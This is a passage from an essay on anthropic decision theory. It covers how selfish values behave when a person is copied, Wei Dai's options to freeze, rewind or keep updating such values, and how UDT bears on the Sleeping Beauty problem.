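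A commenter replied that an agent needs only a way of pointing to itself. A number in a computer's memory can point to a place on its disk, and it still picks out the same data if someone moves the whole computer. This kind of pointing works well for ordinary people, but copying the computer produces two pointers to two different disks. Each of the woman's copies would likewise use "me" for herself, and they would no longer agree about which outcome was best.

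Dai saw three options for someone who already has selfish values. She could freeze them by replacing "me" with a fixed description of the person she now is. She could rewind them to what they were before some of her observations changed them. Or she could keep a decision theory that updates, even if it seems irrational, perhaps because she values a way of deciding that isn't too alien to her.

Suppose that copy 1 has seen her room number and that only she has a button. The options then lead to different behaviour:

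| Option | Whom she cares about | Does she rob copy 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze her values now | The person in room 1, under a fixed description | Yes |
| Rewind them to before the copying | Both copies | No |
| Rewind them to before her first observation | Everyone | No, and she wouldn't rob a stranger either |
| Keep updating | Whoever she finds herself to be | Yes |

Whether she freezes the description or keeps updating matters the next time someone copies her. If the frozen description covers all later copies of the person in room 1, those copies will share the same goal and won't rob one another. If she keeps updating, each new copy will again care only about itself. An updating egoist who foresees the first robbery but doesn't know which room she will be in expects $90 on average instead of $100, so she would pay up to $10 beforehand to have the button removed.

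Dai thought that an AI of the third kind would judge its options by its current values and would therefore keep those values fixed. People can also ask whether their values should have changed, which gives them a reason to consider rewinding the changes. But rewinding all the way removes selfishness, and stopping partway requires a reason for choosing that point. Armstrong also doubts that selfishness is a stable concept, since agents that could change their definition of it would have a motive to do so.

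### Whether the problem has only moved

One objection to this approach is that it moves the problem from belief into utility without solving it. If someone asks whether she will be the copy who suffers, UDT instead requires her to say how much she cares about each copy. Dai acknowledged a version of this problem in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, where he wrote that treating probabilities as degrees of caring adds another hard problem to a pile labelled "values", where it may never be solved.

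One reply is that Beauty faces the question about values whichever rule for belief she adopts, because she has to decide how much her other wakings matter. A credence of 2/3 in tails doesn't determine what she will pay for her ticket. With that credence, she will pay up to 2/3 of a pound if she follows CDT, and up to 4/5 if she follows EDT and cares about both wakings. For a halfer, the corresponding limits are 1/2 and 2/3. Once Beauty has decided how much her other wakings matter, she can find the best policy without a credence about which day it is. Armstrong adds that thirding breaks down when the expected number of observers is infinite, while his method still works if utilities are bounded or there are only finitely many options.

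This is a good reply about choice, but it assumes that people have values that cover such cases, or can work them out. Someone facing torture who wants only that it not happen to her doesn't yet have a utility function over worlds with a thousand copies of her, and Armstrong's two kinds of selfishness show that she could extend that preference to them in more than one way. The reply also doesn't help Yudkowsky, who wanted to know what he would see even when he had nothing to decide.

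The line between belief and value may be unclear. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* wondered whether people have selfish values, or whether they care about everyone but implicitly and falsely believe that other people's experiences are less real than their own. Both descriptions could fit the same behaviour. The commenter thought choosing between them would involve a moral judgement, even with detailed evidence about how the brain works.
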